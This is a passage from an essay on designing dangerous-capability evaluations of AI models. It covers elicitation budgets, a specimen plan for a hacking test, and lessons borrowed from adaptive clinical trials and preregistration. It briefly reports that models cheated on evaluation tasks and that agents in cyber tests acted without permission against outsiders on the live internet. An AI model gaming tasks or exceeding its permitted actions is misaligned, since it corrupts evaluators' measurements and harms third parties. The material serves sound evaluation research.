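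METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation using the procedure or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Later practice at AISI and METR

AISI set out its own procedure in July 2025, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers had found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to transfer from one model or task to another. Under the protocol, researchers choose a baseline to show how much the elicitation added, name the type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. The accompanying checklist covers finding and fixing egregious failures, using tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers also report negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat searches that failed.

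AISI standardises the rest of the experiment but leaves the prompt to the researcher's skill. It treats the more creative parts of the work as "evolving norms", which a working group coordinates. But a researcher who is told to exhaust the useful techniques can't tell when the work is finished, so a plan would need to specify a number of techniques or hours.

The International Network recommends dividing tasks into three separate sets and refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for doing so. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the total, and reserve 20–30% for the final score. The Network describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, since a team with a very large collection of tasks wouldn't need to tune on most of it. It calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

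METR's recent work keeps parts of its 2024 approach. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether models perform better with two commercial scaffolds than with METR's own. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better. The METR researcher read transcripts from tasks where a commercial scaffold had done much worse than METR's. In some cases, the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. Such rejections would count as spurious failures under the 2024 guidelines.

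The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 an allowance of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 an allowance of 16 million. A graph of score against tokens used showed no clear plateau for Opus in Claude Code, so the researcher repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed. At the prices assumed earlier, 8 million tokens cost $16, which would satisfy METR's 2024 rule only for tasks that take an expert about five minutes. The repeat measurement therefore supports the result better than the size of the original allowance does. However, it covers only one model and scaffold, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changes measured capability.

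METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not give a usable number, even with good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its own scaffold. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. More attempts would not have settled how to score the cheating, which a plan has to specify separately from the budget.

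By late 2026, METR was also assessing each developer as a whole. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes examining how a company monitors its AI agents and how much AI speeds up the company's research. It still publishes evaluations of single models, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### Matching the effort to an attacker

Testers need a reason for the size of the budget they choose. For misuse, though not for harm a model might cause on its own, they can base it on the resources they estimate the malicious actors they fear could use. AISI's protocol distinguishes these actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power.

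Suppose the concern is a criminal group of three people with some hacking experience, who can work full-time for eight weeks and spend $2,000 on computation. They have 3 × 8 × 40 = 960 person-hours and, at $2 per million tokens, can buy 1 billion tokens. They can't fine-tune the model, because the developer offers it only through a paid service.

The testers have to adjust these totals. The group needs to break into only one network and could spend most of its tokens there, but the testers have to make a comparable effort on each of many tasks to measure how often the model succeeds. They may therefore need far more computation than the group has. They may need fewer person-hours, because they have more experience and a version of the model that seldom refuses. How many fewer is a guess. If one tester's hour is worth six of the group's, 160 hours are enough, but if it's worth only two, the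 testers need 480.

Errors in several such guesses multiply. If the group's hours, its skill and the price of tokens were each three times as favourable to the group as the testers assumed, its effective effort would be 27 times as large. The testers also don't know how many groups there are. If each of 100 independent groups has a 1% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The first group to succeed can also share the method, and the others then need hardly any budget.

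The estimate is harder still when a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model and keep trying for years. OpenAI faced this problem before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), researchers trained the model on data chosen for the dangerous subjects, taught it to use a browser and a command line, and let it make several attempts, keeping the best. Even then, on OpenAI's internal evaluations as a whole, it scored below the company's o3 model, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" capability threshold. On biological risk benchmarks, it was about level with the best existing open-weight models or slightly ahead of them.

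OpenAI explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it asked outsiders to review the method instead of repeating the work because the work took so many resources. METR, one of the reviewers, made 17 recommendations, according to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). OpenAI set the scope of the review. When outside testers lack the resources of a realistic attacker, a review like this may be the only independent check available, and the outsiders are then judging a search that the developer designed.

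### A specimen plan

The plan below is for an invented test of whether a model could help the three-person group break into a company's network. The tasks are separate steps in a break-in, and each takes an expert about an hour.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 in total: 4 for exploration, 56 for tuning and 40 kept sealed for the final score |
| Pass | At least one success in five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt |
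| Threshold | Eight passes out of 40 trigger stronger safeguards |
| Floor | 160 person-hours from at least two experienced security testers; fine-tuning until the model refuses fewer than 1% of tuning tasks; 150 distinct set-ups, each tried on ten tuning tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Choosing the final set-up | Run the best three of the first 100 set-ups and the best two of the last 50 once on all 56 tuning tasks, with 100 million tokens per attempt; keep the winner |
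| Adaptation | Before the final run, the team may change any prompt, tool or scaffold. During it, the team must repair spurious failures and may change nothing else. Two people classify each failure separately, and a disagreement counts as spurious |
| Extension for more searching | Add 80 person-hours and 75 set-ups if a late set-up passes at least four more of the 56 tuning tasks than the best early one |
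| Extension for more tokens | Rerun the winner on ten tuning tasks with 400 million tokens. If it passes at least two more, use 400 million per attempt in the final run |
| Cap | Two extensions for more searching |
| Safety halt | Stop all runs if an agent contacts any address outside the test network |
| Report | Effort spent on each item, scores for every set-up, the final score before and after repairs, and the score with cheating counted as failure, counted as success and left out |

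The allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt meets METR's rule of twice the labour cost at the prices assumed earlier. Five attempts give each final task 500 million tokens, half of what the criminal group could buy, assuming the group would use the other half to find a method. If every attempt used its full allowance, the search would take 15 billion tokens, the comparison of five set-ups 28 billion, the check with more tokens 4 billion, and the final run 20 billion. The total would be 67 billion tokens, or $134,000, before any extension. If the check shows that the model needs the larger allowance, the cost of the final run alone rises from $40,000 to $160,000. A team should secure that money before it starts, because otherwise it will have a financial reason to conclude that the extra tokens don't matter.

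The plan includes more tasks in the final set than the International Network suggests, because a small final set would make the decision depend heavily on luck. Even with 40 tasks, a model that could pass 30% of all such tasks would score seven or fewer about 6% of the time. A late set-up will also sometimes gain four tasks by chance and trigger the extension for more searching. An unnecessary extension adds two weeks of work for one person, which is a much smaller problem than stopping too early.

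The safety halt is there because cyber tests can harm outsiders. In July 2026, AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. Under this plan, the team must repair the test network and repeat any halted run, which doesn't count as a failed attempt.

If the model passes eight or more tasks, the safeguards are triggered, even if the team hasn't yet met the floor. If the model passes fewer than eight, the team may report that it didn't find the capability at this level of effort, but only once it has met the floor and carried out any extensions. If the team runs out of time or money before then, or if late set-ups are still improving when it reaches the cap, the result is inconclusive and the developer can't use it to justify a release without safeguards.

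The floor of 160 person-hours is the weakest number in the plan because it rests on a guess that one tester's hour is worth six of the group's. A developer that wanted a low score could argue for a ratio of ten, which would cut the floor to 96 hours, and could then meet that lower floor.

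## Adaptive clinical trials as a model for planned flexibility

Drug companies test their own products and lose money when the results are bad, much like an AI developer testing its own model. Regulators still let them change a trial partway through if they specify beforehand what they may change, when, and on what evidence. A company can stop a trial early, recruit more patients, or drop a dose that isn't working. Statisticians have worked out how much each of these changes raises the risk of a wrong conclusion, and how to compensate.

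### Looking at the results early

In a conventional trial, researchers recruit a fixed number of patients and test the drug's effect once, at the end. In a group sequential trial, they also test it at planned points along the way and can stop once the evidence is strong enough. Fewer patients then get the inferior treatment, and a good drug reaches the market sooner. The main American guidance on such trials, the Food and Drug Administration's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), estimates that adding one early test, under a common stopping rule, cuts the average number of patients by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as hoped.

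Each extra look also gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective by luck. Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers analyse the data five times at equal intervals, stopping as soon as p falls below .05. This means they stop when the z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, goes beyond ±1.96. If the five analyses used separate patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. But each analysis includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. The correlation between the z-scores at look j and a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.45 for looks one and five and 0.89 for looks four and five. With these correlations, the chance of a false alarm is 14.2%, nearly three times the intended 5%.

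Anyone can check that figure by simulation. Each run draws five random numbers from a standard normal distribution, keeps a running total, and divides the total after k draws by √k. The share of runs in which at least one of the five results lies beyond ±1.96 should be close to the figure.

Researchers can bring the rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The FDA describes two classic methods, which Pocock published in 1977 and O'Brien and Fleming in 1979. Pocock's threshold is the same at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold is 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k.

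| Look | Share of data | Pocock: z needed (p-value) | O'Brien–Fleming: z needed (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (.016) | 4.56 (.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (.016) | 3.23 (.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (.016) | 2.63 (.0084) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (.016) | 2.28 (.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (.016) | 2.04 (.041) |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's. A z-score of 2.5 at the second look ends the trial under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien and Fleming's. However, Pocock's rule makes success harder at the final look, where a z-score of 2.2 would be enough in a conventional trial or under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not under Pocock's. To have a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect, a company using Pocock's rule must be ready to recruit about 21% more patients than in a conventional trial, compared with about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's.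 If the drug works that well, the average trial needs about two-thirds of the conventional number of patients under Pocock's rule and three-quarters under O'Brien and Fleming's.

The large PARADIGM-HF trial compared a new heart failure treatment, LCZ696, with an established drug, enalapril. The main outcome was death from cardiovascular causes or a hospital stay for heart failure. Researchers planned three early analyses, after one-third, one-half and two-thirds of the expected number of these events, and set a boundary for stopping if LCZ696 was clearly better. The results crossed the boundary at the third analysis, and the trial stopped. According to the FDA, this design gave an answer sooner than a trial of fixed size would have.

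Both classic methods require researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks, but patients may enrol slowly and reviewers may have to meet on particular dates. Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible method in 1983. Researchers choose an error-spending function, f(t), which sets how much of the 5% the trial may use by the time a fraction t of the data is in. At each look, they set the threshold so that the chance of a first false alarm there equals the increase in f since the previous look. If f rises in a straight line and the first look comes halfway, the trial can use 2.5% at that look, which gives a threshold of 2.24. A function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's rule allows about 0.3% by the halfway point, and one that imitates Pocock's allows about 3.1%.

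The researchers can reschedule an interim analysis because enrolment is slow, but not because of the drug's results so far. The FDA gives the example of moving the next analysis earlier because the current result is close to the stopping boundary, which would raise the false-positive rate.

### Giving up, adding patients and dropping treatments

Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, meaning that the drug is unlikely to succeed if the trial continues. Stopping for futility can't produce a false positive, so a company can usually ignore its own futility rule without weakening the 5% guarantee. Regulators call such a rule nonbinding. A company can instead make the rule binding and, in return, use a slightly easier threshold for success. If it then continues the trial after meeting the rule for stopping, FDA will probably conclude that the trial failed to show that the drug works, whatever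 the final result.

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, recommends nonbinding rules for when to give up on a drug during a trial. That decision often depends on safety and other outcomes that a formula leaves out. Under either binding or nonbinding rules, researchers may abandon a drug that works because its early results were poor.

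Sometimes a company can't tell at the outset how many patients a trial needs. In a trial of Eliprodil for severe head injuries, researchers didn't know how patients on placebo would fare. They planned to check the outcomes of all the patients together partway through, without separating the two groups, and the check led them to raise the target from 400 patients to 450. Such changes have little or no effect on the false-positive rate, because the researchers still don't know whether the drug is outperforming the placebo.

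A company that compares the treatment and control groups before changing the sample size can more than double its false-positive rate if it makes no correction. One remedy is to analyse the patients from before and after the change separately, then combine the two z-scores with weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, the combined score is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, so scores of 1.2 and 1.8 give 2.12, which exceeds the 5% significance threshold of 1.96. The weights stay the same even if the company doubles the number of patients in the second analysis. If the drug has no effect, z₂ has the same distribution however many patients it is based on, so the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

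A trial can also begin with several treatments and drop the weaker ones. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, compared several treatments with one shared control group and let researchers drop any that did poorly in an interim analysis. A human papillomavirus vaccine trial started with three dose formulations and continued with one. Choosing the treatment with the best results tends to overstate its effect. If three doses have identical effects and the errors in their estimates are independent, the best-looking dose will appear better than it is by 0.85 standard errors on average. FDA and ICH therefore ask companies to use methods that account for the selection, and ICH wants them to name every candidate treatment beforehand.

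### Keeping the interim results from the company

Applying these rules requires access to interim results, and FDA and ICH want the people with that access to have no part in running the trial. A separate group of statisticians prepares the results, and an independent data monitoring committee reviews them. ICH strongly recommends that nobody else see the results by treatment group while the trial is under way. The committee normally tells the company only what to do next, such as continue or recruit more patients, not how well the drug is doing.

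The rule guards against both manipulation and unintended changes in behaviour. Doctors who saw a disappointing early result might take it as proof that the drug doesn't work and try less hard to keep patients in the trial. The missing data would make the final result less reliable, and no statistical method can repair that.

Even an instruction to recruit more patients can reveal a trial's results. If the new recruitment target depends on the drug's apparent effect, anyone who knows the rule for setting it can calculate that effect from the target. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible targets, so that each fits a wide range of results, and keeping the exact rule in a confidential document.

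### What regulators ask for

When an adaptive trial is meant to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, the FDA expects the company to control the chance of a wrong conclusion, estimate the drug's effect reliably, specify the design completely in advance, and protect the trial's integrity. A complete specification covers the number and timing of the early analyses, what may change, the statistical methods, and the exact rule for each decision. The FDA allows the committee monitoring the trial some discretion to depart from these rules, but the plan has to provide for that discretion, list what might justify a departure, and use statistical methods that remain valid when one happens.

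ICH adds that an adaptive trial should make sense within the whole programme of research on the drug. For example, a company shouldn't use one to avoid earlier studies of which dose to give. The company also has to justify choosing an adaptive design over the alternatives. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected that this takes more work than justifying an ordinary trial.

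When a design is too complicated for a formula to give its error rates, both bodies want simulations. The company simulates many thousands of trials, including some in which the drug has no effect, and counts how often the design reaches the wrong answer. FDA notes that 100,000 simulated trials are enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The simulations have to cover a range of plausible assumptions, because a design that works well under some assumptions can work badly under others.

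E20 still appears to be a draft as of late 2026. ICH released it for comment in June 2025. A year later, ICH adopted an annex on clinical practice and reported progress on several other guidelines, but *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among them. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH announced the adoption of a guideline on the stability of medicines after its November 2026 meeting. Until ICH completes E20, regional guidance such as FDA's remains valid.

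### What capability testers can borrow

The specimen plan for the hacking test already contains the kind of adaptation rules the FDA asks for, such as its trigger for more searching. Like that plan, some drug trials also set a minimum. In PREVAIL II, a trial of an Ebola treatment, researchers planned to look at the results after every two patients but could not act on them until each group had at least 12.

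Leaving the prompts open also has a precedent. In exploratory trials, which companies run early to choose a dose or a group of patients, ICH accepts a plan that gives general principles for adapting instead of an exact rule, because a separate trial usually follows to confirm the findings. Elicitation on the tuning tasks resembles the exploratory trial, and the final run on sealed tasks resembles the confirmatory one, although the final run can't make up for a poor search for prompts.

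Testers can't copy the separation of roles exactly, because the people writing prompts have to read the transcripts to know what to try next. But an outside reviewer could hold the sealed tasks and decide which failures count as spurious, when the search has reached its required minimum, and whether to grant an extension. The managers responsible for the release date shouldn't see running scores while they control the testers' money and access. If they learned that the model was one passed task short of the threshold, they would have a reason to end the test immediately.

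Simulation may be the most useful practice to borrow, because it can expose a weak rule before anyone spends money on it. In the specimen plan, the team searches longer if the best of two late set-ups passes at least four more of the 56 tuning tasks than the best of three early ones. If all five set-ups have a true pass rate of 20% and results are independent, the rule triggers an unnecessary extension about 10% of the time. If the late set-ups have improved to 30%, a large gain, the rule fails to trigger an extension about 35% of the time.

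Lowering the trigger from four tasks to two would cut the miss rate to 17–18%, but would raise the rate of unnecessary extensions to about 25%. Two is the better trigger, because a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary extension. The pass rates in this calculation are guesses, and anyone writing a real plan would need to try others, including cases where some tasks are much harder than the rest.

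### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA's statistical rules mainly exist to stop companies from selling drugs that don't work, so they limit false positives. A drug trial therefore needs strict boundaries for stopping early with a success, but can treat its futility rules as advice. In a capability test, the more dangerous error is a false negative, so testers can stop at the first genuine success but need a strict rule for when to give up.

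Repeated looks can still cause an error in the opposite direction, by making a model less likely to trigger the safeguards. Under the specimen plan, a model with a 30% pass rate has about a 6% chance of not triggering them. If the developer could repeat the final run with new tasks up to five times and keep the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 25%. The plan should therefore allow only one final run, or specify how the team will combine the results of several.

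Researchers running an adaptive drug trial know what they are testing before they begin. They can drop one of three doses, but if they add a fourth after seeing how patients respond, they can't treat it as part of the original plan. The FDA strongly discourages companies from making unplanned changes after comparing the groups unless they consult it first, because such changes prevent anyone from calculating the error rate reliably. In a capability test, the prompt that works may not exist when the team writes its plan. The team can register how it will search for prompts, but the result then reflects the search and the people or model carrying it out, as well as the model under test.

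The mathematics of repeatedly checking interim results also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. Some trials assign more new patients to whichever treatment is ahead, and ICH warns that these trials can produce false positives if the patients who join later are healthier. In a search for a capability, testers try to improve later attempts by studying earlier failures. Fifty failed prompts are therefore weak evidence that the fifty-first will fail if it corrects a fault that all the others shared.

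That makes it dangerous to borrow a futility rule from drug trials. In the earlier hacking example, a committee that projected the trend forward would have stopped the test after the 50 failures caused by the formatting fault. Futility rules make more sense for repeated attempts with the same set-up, because those attempts are more comparable to one another. A team can reasonably abandon a prompt after 20 failures, but that isn't enough reason to end the search.

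### The closer parallel: non-inferiority trials

In most drug trials, the company hopes to find a difference between its drug and a placebo. Careless work tends to hide that difference, so the company has a reason to run the trial well. The incentive changes in a non-inferiority trial, where the company wants to show that its drug is not much worse than an established one. Companies often run these trials when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They set a margin in advance and succeed if the confidence interval rules out a shortfall larger than that margin.

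Suppose an infection clears up in 50% of patients without treatment, 80% with an established antibiotic, and only 65% with a new one. The new drug should fail a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 10 percentage points. If the trial is well run and has 1,500 patients in each group, the expected difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 18, so the drug's maker can't claim non-inferiority.

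If the company runs the trial carelessly and 60% of patients in both groups never take their tablets, the established drug's cure rate falls to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%, and the new drug's falls to 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56%. The expected difference is now 6 points, with an interval from about 2.5 to 9.5, so the inferior drug passes. In a comparison with a placebo, the same carelessness would have hurt the company's case by cutting the drug's apparent benefit from 15 points to 6.

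A developer that hopes to find no dangerous capability is in the same position as the company running the non-inferiority trial. Refusals, broken tools and low token limits all make a capable model look more like a harmless one. Adding tasks doesn't correct this bias and only makes the misleading result more precise, as recruiting more patients who don't take their tablets would in the trial.

Regulators deal with this problem by asking for assay sensitivity, which ICH's older guideline on choosing control groups, E10, defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A company can support a claim of assay sensitivity with evidence that similar earlier trials reliably detected the established drug's effect and that it ran the new trial properly. Earlier trials don't always provide this evidence. For instance, depression trials quite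 often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo.

If giving some patients a placebo is ethical, the company can add a placebo group to test the trial's sensitivity directly. In the careless antibiotic trial, 50% of the placebo group would recover, compared with 62% on the established drug. That 12-point benefit is statistically significant, so the trial would pass a simple check that the established drug beat placebo. To catch the problem, reviewers would also have to notice that earlier trials had found a 30-point benefit.

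In a capability test, the counterpart of the established drug is a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Evidence that the test was run properly would include how often the model refused, how many runs crashed, and whether the scaffold carried out the model's commands.

Non-inferiority trials also put the burden of proof on the company, which must rule out an unacceptable shortfall. Under the specimen plan, the developer avoids the extra safeguards if the model passes seven or fewer of the 40 final tasks. Suppose instead that the developer had to show, at the 5% level, that the model's true pass rate was below 20%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass three or fewer tasks about 3% of the time and four or fewer about 8% of the time. The developer would therefore need a score of three or less, and a score of seven would not establish whether the true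 rate was below 20%.

This stricter standard protects against luck in the final run but not against poor elicitation. The hacking model's original score of 0 out of 50 would have met it easily. Finding the formatting fault would have required reading the transcripts or running a model known to be capable through the same scaffold with the same prompt.

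## Registered reports and logs of deviations

Even carefully written rules for adapting won't cover every problem testers run into. When no rule applies, testers can follow the plan and report a score they know to be wrong, or they can change the plan. On the third of the four views, they should change it and record what they did, when, why and with what effect, so that readers can judge how far the change undermines the result. Many psychologists see preregistration this way and call it "a plan, not a prison". Psychology journals now provide about a decade of evidence on how well this approach works.

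### Review before the data

In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Ordinary preregistration in psychology doesn't require anyone to read the plan, but here reviewers assess it and can ask for changes, such as a larger sample. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result. When the study is finished, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and explained any departures.

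Journals promise to publish registered reports whatever the results, so researchers don't need a significant result to get published. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap has other causes, since many registered reports are replications, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

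Parapsychologists tried something similar long before other psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that these early reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field. Most scientists think the effects parapsychologists study don't exist, so the lower rate probably means fewer false positives.

Filing a plan without review seems to have less effect. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no registered plan. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did tend to have larger samples. None of these comparisons is an experiment, but together they suggest that review and the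 promise to publish matter more than filing a plan.

Capability testers could fairly easily adopt the promise to publish. Before a test begins, the developer could agree in writing that an outside institute may publish whatever it finds. In psychology the promise mostly helps null results get published, but here it would protect positive results, which a developer has more reason to withhold. Review is harder to adopt because it can take months, and outside testers may have the model for only a few days. An institute could have its plan for a whole family of tests reviewed once, then send reviewers only the changes for each new model.

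### Formats for open-ended work

Registered reports suit studies that researchers can describe fully in advance. Researchers have also devised formats for less predictable work.

The journal *Cortex* introduced exploratory reports, in which researchers present the whole study as exploration, not as a test of a hypothesis, and share the data. A testing team could publish its search for prompts this way, separately from the final score, so that other teams could learn from the prompts that failed.

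Standard operating procedures are a laboratory's written defaults for problems that a plan doesn't cover. If a plan has no rule for participants who drop out, for example, the researchers apply the default instead of choosing a rule after seeing the data. Such defaults would suit capability testers, because the same team tests one model after another and meets the same problems each time. The defaults could cover refusals, crashed runs, service outages and commands that the scaffold rejects.

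With incremental registration, researchers register one stage of a project at a time and use what they learn to plan the next. Hofman and colleagues propose a short version of this for predictive modelling, with two registrations. Incremental registration works best when each stage uses fresh data.

Ecologists have developed adaptive preregistration for studies that build statistical models, where the right model depends on checks that require the data. Researchers register the decisions they expect to face and how they will make them, then update the plan as they go, using software that keeps every earlier version.

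### How often researchers say that they departed from the plan

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article with a preregistration badge published in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. It found 38 plans but excluded 11, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis.

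The researchers followed their plan in every respect in only two of the remaining 27 studies, and disclosed every departure in one more. In the other 24 (89%), they left at least one departure partly or wholly undisclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so the true share may be higher.

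Some departures were trivial. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children by mistake instead of the planned 80. A new exclusion rule is more worrying, because researchers can choose it after seeing which participants weaken the result.

Later studies also found that articles often depart from their preregistered plans. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a Dutch study of 459 preregistered studies that found more than half of the articles added or omitted hypotheses. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four of the papers it checked (28%) either followed the plan or disclosed every departure.

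In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) argue that preregistration can still be valuable when researchers depart from their plans, provided they document the departures well. They propose a standard table. Each row gives the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, the reason, whether they had already seen the data, and how the change should affect a reader's view of the result. The timing column is especially useful because a change made before anyone has seen the data can't be a response to the results.

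### When a deviation weakens a test

Documenting a change doesn't settle whether it was a good one. In *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024), Lakens proposes that researchers judge a change by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. The idea comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose blog post *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) endorses severity as a justification for preregistration.

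Lakens lists five reasons to depart from a plan: an unforeseen event, a mistake in the plan, missing information, an untested assumption that turns out to be wrong, and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis. An auxiliary hypothesis is a background assumption that the test depends on, such as the assumption that a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure.

A capability test usually tests the claim that the model lacks the capability. The test is severe if a capable model would probably pass it. In the earlier example of 50 hacking tasks with a threshold of ten passes, suppose the model can really pass 30% of such tasks. With the misformatted prompt, it has no chance of reaching ten, so the test has no severity. After the repair, its chance is about 96%, so departing from the plan made the test far more severe. If the team had instead halved the token limit partway through, a capable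 model would have been more likely to fail, and a null result would have been weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes a similar point about statistics. A researcher who departs from a plan may avoid a flawed procedure, or may introduce choices that depend on the data and invalidate the result. The departure alone gives little evidence of which happened.

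Rubin (2025) objects that a plan that allows unplanned deviations does not make a test's severity easier to judge. To judge it, readers need to know what the researchers would have done if the results had been different, and a log records only what they did. In the hacking example, the team read the transcripts because the model had failed everything. Nobody knows whether the team would have looked for faults if the model had passed nine times, one short of the threshold.

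The objection is a good one, but testers can partly answer it. They can commit to reading a fixed share of transcripts whatever the score, because a team that looks for errors only among the passes will miss false failures. They can also log every check, including those that led to no change.

### Gringras's study of scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an unusually detailed example of a registered AI evaluation that departed from its plan. The study examined whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. It tested six leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four sets of questions. These measured social bias, belief in common misconceptions, whether the model refuses the right requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks).

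Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies, and combined their answers. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112.

The registered plan set an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that might affect a deployment decision. A scaffold counted as equivalent to direct use if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lay entirely within that margin.

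| Scaffold | Change in safety score (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.3 | Yes |
| Critic | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.3 | Yes |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 (95% interval) | No |

The first two effects were statistically significant but small enough to meet the equivalence margin. With a margin of one point, neither scaffold would have counted as equivalent, so it matters that Gringras chose the margin before seeing the intervals. The map-reduce result amounts to one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

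Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use on a single set of questions, only four met the equivalence margin.

Gringras's original plan registered 500 questions to measure sycophancy, but they came from the wrong part of a collection by Anthropic and instead asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. After discovering this, Gringras filed an addendum with 500 questions in which a user expresses an opinion and the model has to choose whether to agree. The original questions stayed in the study as a control unrelated to safety.

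In Lakens's terms, an auxiliary hypothesis had failed, and following the plan would have been badly misleading. On the factual questions, the only significant effect was that map-reduce raised Opus's score by 10.8 points. A researcher who trusted the label could have reported that map-reduce makes Opus less sycophantic, when results on the proper questions point strongly the other way. The addendum's drawback is that Gringras replaced the questions after data collection had begun, so this part of the study has weaker protection than the rest. But the mistake was so plain that there is little reason to suspect Gringras of searching for a better result.

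Another departure from the plan made the study worse. The plan called for a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal, but an earlier version of the paper used a list of keywords instead. The two methods agreed poorly. One exploratory measure of how DeepSeek's model handled borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under the keyword method but rose by 3.6 under the language model judge. Gringras returned to the registered method and reports that the keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

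A configuration error also limited scaffolded runs to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. In the refusal test, 42% of Gemini's logged answers used at least 1,000 tokens in their final call, compared with 2% of GPT-5.2's. The lower limit could therefore have cut off Gemini's answers far more often than GPT-5.2's.

Gringras's table of deviations has nine entries, four of which describe departures that have since been corrected. It lists the registered method beside the one used but gives few reasons and no dates, so readers can't tell from the table alone whether each change came before or after the results. The table also omits the change of sycophancy questions, which the paper discloses elsewhere.

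The main results also prompted a new experiment. Gringras noticed that map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the parts on. Gringras then tested how much format matters by giving five models 220 questions both with and without options. Without options, scores rose by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 for bias, but fell by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. Because the two formats were also scored differently, format alone may not explain the gaps.

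Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting its data but did not register it, and labels it exploratory because the idea came from the main results. The label is cautious, since an experiment on new data can test an idea wherever the idea came from. The experiment lacks only an independent record of when the design was fixed.

### Two plans that changed along the way

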